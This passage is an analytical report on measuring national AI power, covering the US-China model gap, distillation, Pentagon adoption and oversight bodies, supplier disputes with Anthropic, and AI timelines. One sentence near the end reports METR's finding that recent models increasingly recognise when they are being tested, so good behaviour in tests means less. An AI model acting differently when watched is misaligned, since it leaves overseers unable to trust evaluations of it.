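| 97 | 1,480 | 1,472 |
| 180 | 4,800 | 2,800 |

Borea is ahead for the first 97 days despite having a fifth of the computing power. Alvia's advantage in computing power would not help it in a two-month crisis over an island, but would probably be decisive in a long war. The cheapest way for Alvia to improve its position would be to sign the contracts and complete staff security clearances in advance. If it cut the delay to 20 days, it would overtake Borea on day 30.

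Token counts can mislead because tokens differ in value. If Borea's models need twice as many tokens to do the same work, its effective output halves and Alvia overtakes it after about 74 days. Extra tokens also help far more in searching for software flaws than in judging an enemy's intentions. Pruet and colleagues concede that nobody has yet used output on this scale to change the foundations of a nation's power, so for now token counts describe only potential.

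In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), Clancy and Naugle suggest different national measures, modelled on how analysts rank air forces by generations of jet fighter. They would measure a country's total computing power, count its frontier models in the newest and earlier generations, and calculate what share of each is under national control. National control matters because a country could have plenty of inference compute and still depend on foreign models to use it. Counting models is less convincing, since ten nearly identical models are little more useful than one.

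### How quickly rivals catch up

American experts estimate that China is about six months or less behind the United States in the most advanced models, according to New York Times reporting relayed in ChinaTechNews.com's *US AI arms race* (2026). If the length of tasks that AI agents can finish doubles every four months, a six-month lag means the leader's agents can finish tasks nearly three times as long. The estimate probably relies on released models, so it would be wrong if either country's laboratories were holding back much better ones. American companies do have stronger models than they sell.

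Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites a narrower gap. On Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model leads the best Chinese one by 2.7%, down from 17% in 2023. On a rating of about 1,500, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, so voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. But votes on chatbot answers are a poor measure of ability in hacking or weapons research, where the gap could be much wider.

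Elbaum attributes much of the narrowing to distillation, which means training a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a better "teacher". The developer collects the teacher's answers to many questions, along with its reasoning where that is visible. This works even when the teacher's owner keeps the model itself secret, because distillation requires only its answers. It also makes export controls on chips less effective, since copying skills takes far less computing than discovering them.

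Elbaum's main cost comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is. Elbaum compares the $600 that Stanford researchers spent on a student model in 2023 with the $82,000 cost of training Meta's Llama. But the $600 covered only the last step, in which a copy of the already trained Llama learned from an OpenAI model's answers. Distillation also requires access to a teacher model, so it can help a developer catch up but doesn't obviously let anyone take the lead.

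To protect the American lead, Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaison officers in AI companies and get exclusive use of breakthrough models for a period before release. The liaison officers would be valuable even if they only provided warning. Exclusive use is harder to justify, because it would also keep the models from banks and power companies that need them to find flaws in their own software.

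Models that anyone can download are a separate concern because nobody can recall them. In December 2026, Amazon released one called Ergo. It passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85% (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, December 2026). China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. For each dangerous ability, planners would need to track how many months pass between the first model that has it and the first downloadable model that does. That interval is roughly how long safeguards at a few companies can contain the ability.

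### Adoption

A rival with good models may still not know how to use them. Horowitz argues that an innovation spreads slowly among armed forces when it costs a lot or requires a lot of organisational change. A chatbot for writing memos requires little money or reorganisation. Software that replaces a planning staff may be cheap, but it threatens careers and changes who makes decisions, so his theory predicts slow adoption. Danzig's remark about a diner whose jaw is "wired shut" refers to this organisational obstacle. Another expert who spoke to Pruet and colleagues blamed a "visceral belief gap", meaning that leaders have heard the facts about AI but have not absorbed them.

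The Pentagon has tried to speed up its adoption of AI. It has given staff across the department access to Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Collins (2026) reports that a task force has placed technical experts in operational units to help them use the department's AI platform.

A military's access to AI is easy to count but reveals little about how it uses AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office, gives a total of 378 AI uses that the Pentagon had reported by February. Maven and a minor office tool each count once in that total. A better indicator would be the share of plans or intelligence reports that staff begin with AI, along with how often they correct or reject its work. Without the second number, a staff that accepts everything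 would look like the most advanced one. An outsider could look for changes in a rival's officer training and promotions, which are harder to fake than an announcement.

Oversight has not kept up with adoption. The Pentagon office responsible for the safe and lawful use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

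### Dependence on a few suppliers

In 2026 the Pentagon learned that an AI company it relied on could refuse some military uses of its models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon found these two conditions unacceptable. According to ChinaTechNews.com, the New York Times reported that Anthropic had cut them down from 25 pages of restrictions.

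In mid-July, large defence contractors received a letter telling them to remove Anthropic's products from software for Air Force weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later, the Pentagon told them they did not have to do so immediately, though the outcome of litigation could change this. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, kept testing Mythos on American military networks and used it to look for weaknesses in foreign ones. A former official likened giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament".

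The government could threaten a company's contracts, but it could not quickly replace a model that was ahead of the alternatives. Planners would need to track how many suppliers could take over each important job and how many days the change would take. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to review its purchasing rules so that it could quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Having several vendors helps less if they all use the same chips or rent the same data centres.

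Supplier disputes also lengthen mobilisation. Alvia's 60-day delay assumed that its companies would cooperate, and a company that went to court could add months. China's government can probably compel its companies more easily and so mobilise faster, but that would not help if their models were worse.

### Who is supposed to be watching

The fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025) required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast how advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, will develop, assess what rivals are doing, and propose defences. It must meet at least every three months and deliver a report, with a public version, by 31 January 2027. Its mandate ends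 on 31 December 2027.

As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed, though the law did not require the Pentagon to announce it. The law gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. They warn that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due, and that its busy members could hand the work to subordinates with less authority.

In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Pentagon to ask how well it could predict Chinese models' abilities before release and estimate the gap with American ones, according to his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.-China AI Strategy* (2026). He also asked how analysts would detect a secret data centre from its power use, cooling or chip deliveries, and how they would know that China was close to AI that rapidly improves itself. Analysts might find a secret data centre using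 satellites and customs records, but they would probably need a source inside the laboratory to know that China was close to self-improving AI.

A second Pentagon team has to write a standard method for assessing the AI models the department uses. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the method is due by June 2027 and assessments of major systems by January 2028. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 64-fold between the act's passage in December 2025 and January 2028. The requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, so it could miss a powerful model used by a small team of hackers or weapons designers.

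The same act bars the Pentagon from using DeepSeek and other AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. But the secretary of defence can grant waivers for research and evaluation (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). Those waivers are worth using, because testing a rival's published models is one of the few ways to measure its capabilities directly. In October, senators from both parties proposed further measures, including reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

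Outside the Pentagon, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests American models and has also tested DeepSeek's. Britain's AISI does similar work and has published more detailed results on hacking. METR's researchers found in November that recent models can increasingly tell when their behaviour is being tested, so good conduct in such a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. In August the US government and the big AI companies discussed government reviews of new models for biological and nuclear risks, but ChinaTechNews.com reports that the policy exempts open models. Many of the leading Chinese models are open, so the reviews would miss much of what planners most need to know about.

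China's nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and state-backed institutes launched in 2025. Outsiders know little about what it tests or whether the Chinese military sees the results. If both countries' testers used even one common measure, each government would be less likely to misjudge the other's progress, though neither would want to reveal its best model's score.

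### Two years, ten years or longer

Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will reach the thresholds these indicators are meant to detect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their forecast depends heavily on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

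A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May gave much later dates, but for a different event, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Both medians are conditional on the event happening this century. The panel answered before the mathematical breakthroughs of the autumn, which changed some forecasters' minds. The two forecasts could also both be roughly right, because the panel's event requires AI to beat professionals in even the hardest occupation, while AI research is a single occupation that AI companies are trying hard to automate.

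Pruet and colleagues argue that the exact date hardly matters. They wrote in February that much of the debate had narrowed to whether far more capable AI was two years away or ten, and that both are short compared with the time institutions take to change. The panel's answers suggest that the debate had not narrowed that much, but the argument holds for submarines even with the later dates. The last Columbia boat should serve until about 2084, so it would face such AI for decades whether the AI arrived in 2028, 2036 or 2050.

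Dates matter much more when a ministry chooses what to do first. If it has two years, a new class of weapon would arrive too late to help, so it should spend on patching software, replacing ciphers and signing contracts for computing power. If it has 25 years, it can redesign its forces, and rushing the redesign would waste money on the wrong threat.

The time a response takes also limits how useful any indicator can be. If an ability doubles every D months and the response takes R months, planners have to start when the indicator is at 1/2^(R/D) of the dangerous level. Suppose the danger begins when agents can finish tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 hours, and that D is four months. A two-year response has to start when the horizon reaches 2.6 hours, which is about where GPT-5 was in the summer of 2025. A ten-year response would have to start at about a billionth of the dangerous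 level, or less than a thousandth of a second of human work. No measurement could give that much warning, so for submarines and warheads, planners have to pay for decoys, spare capacity and designs that are easy to modify before any indicator shows they are needed.
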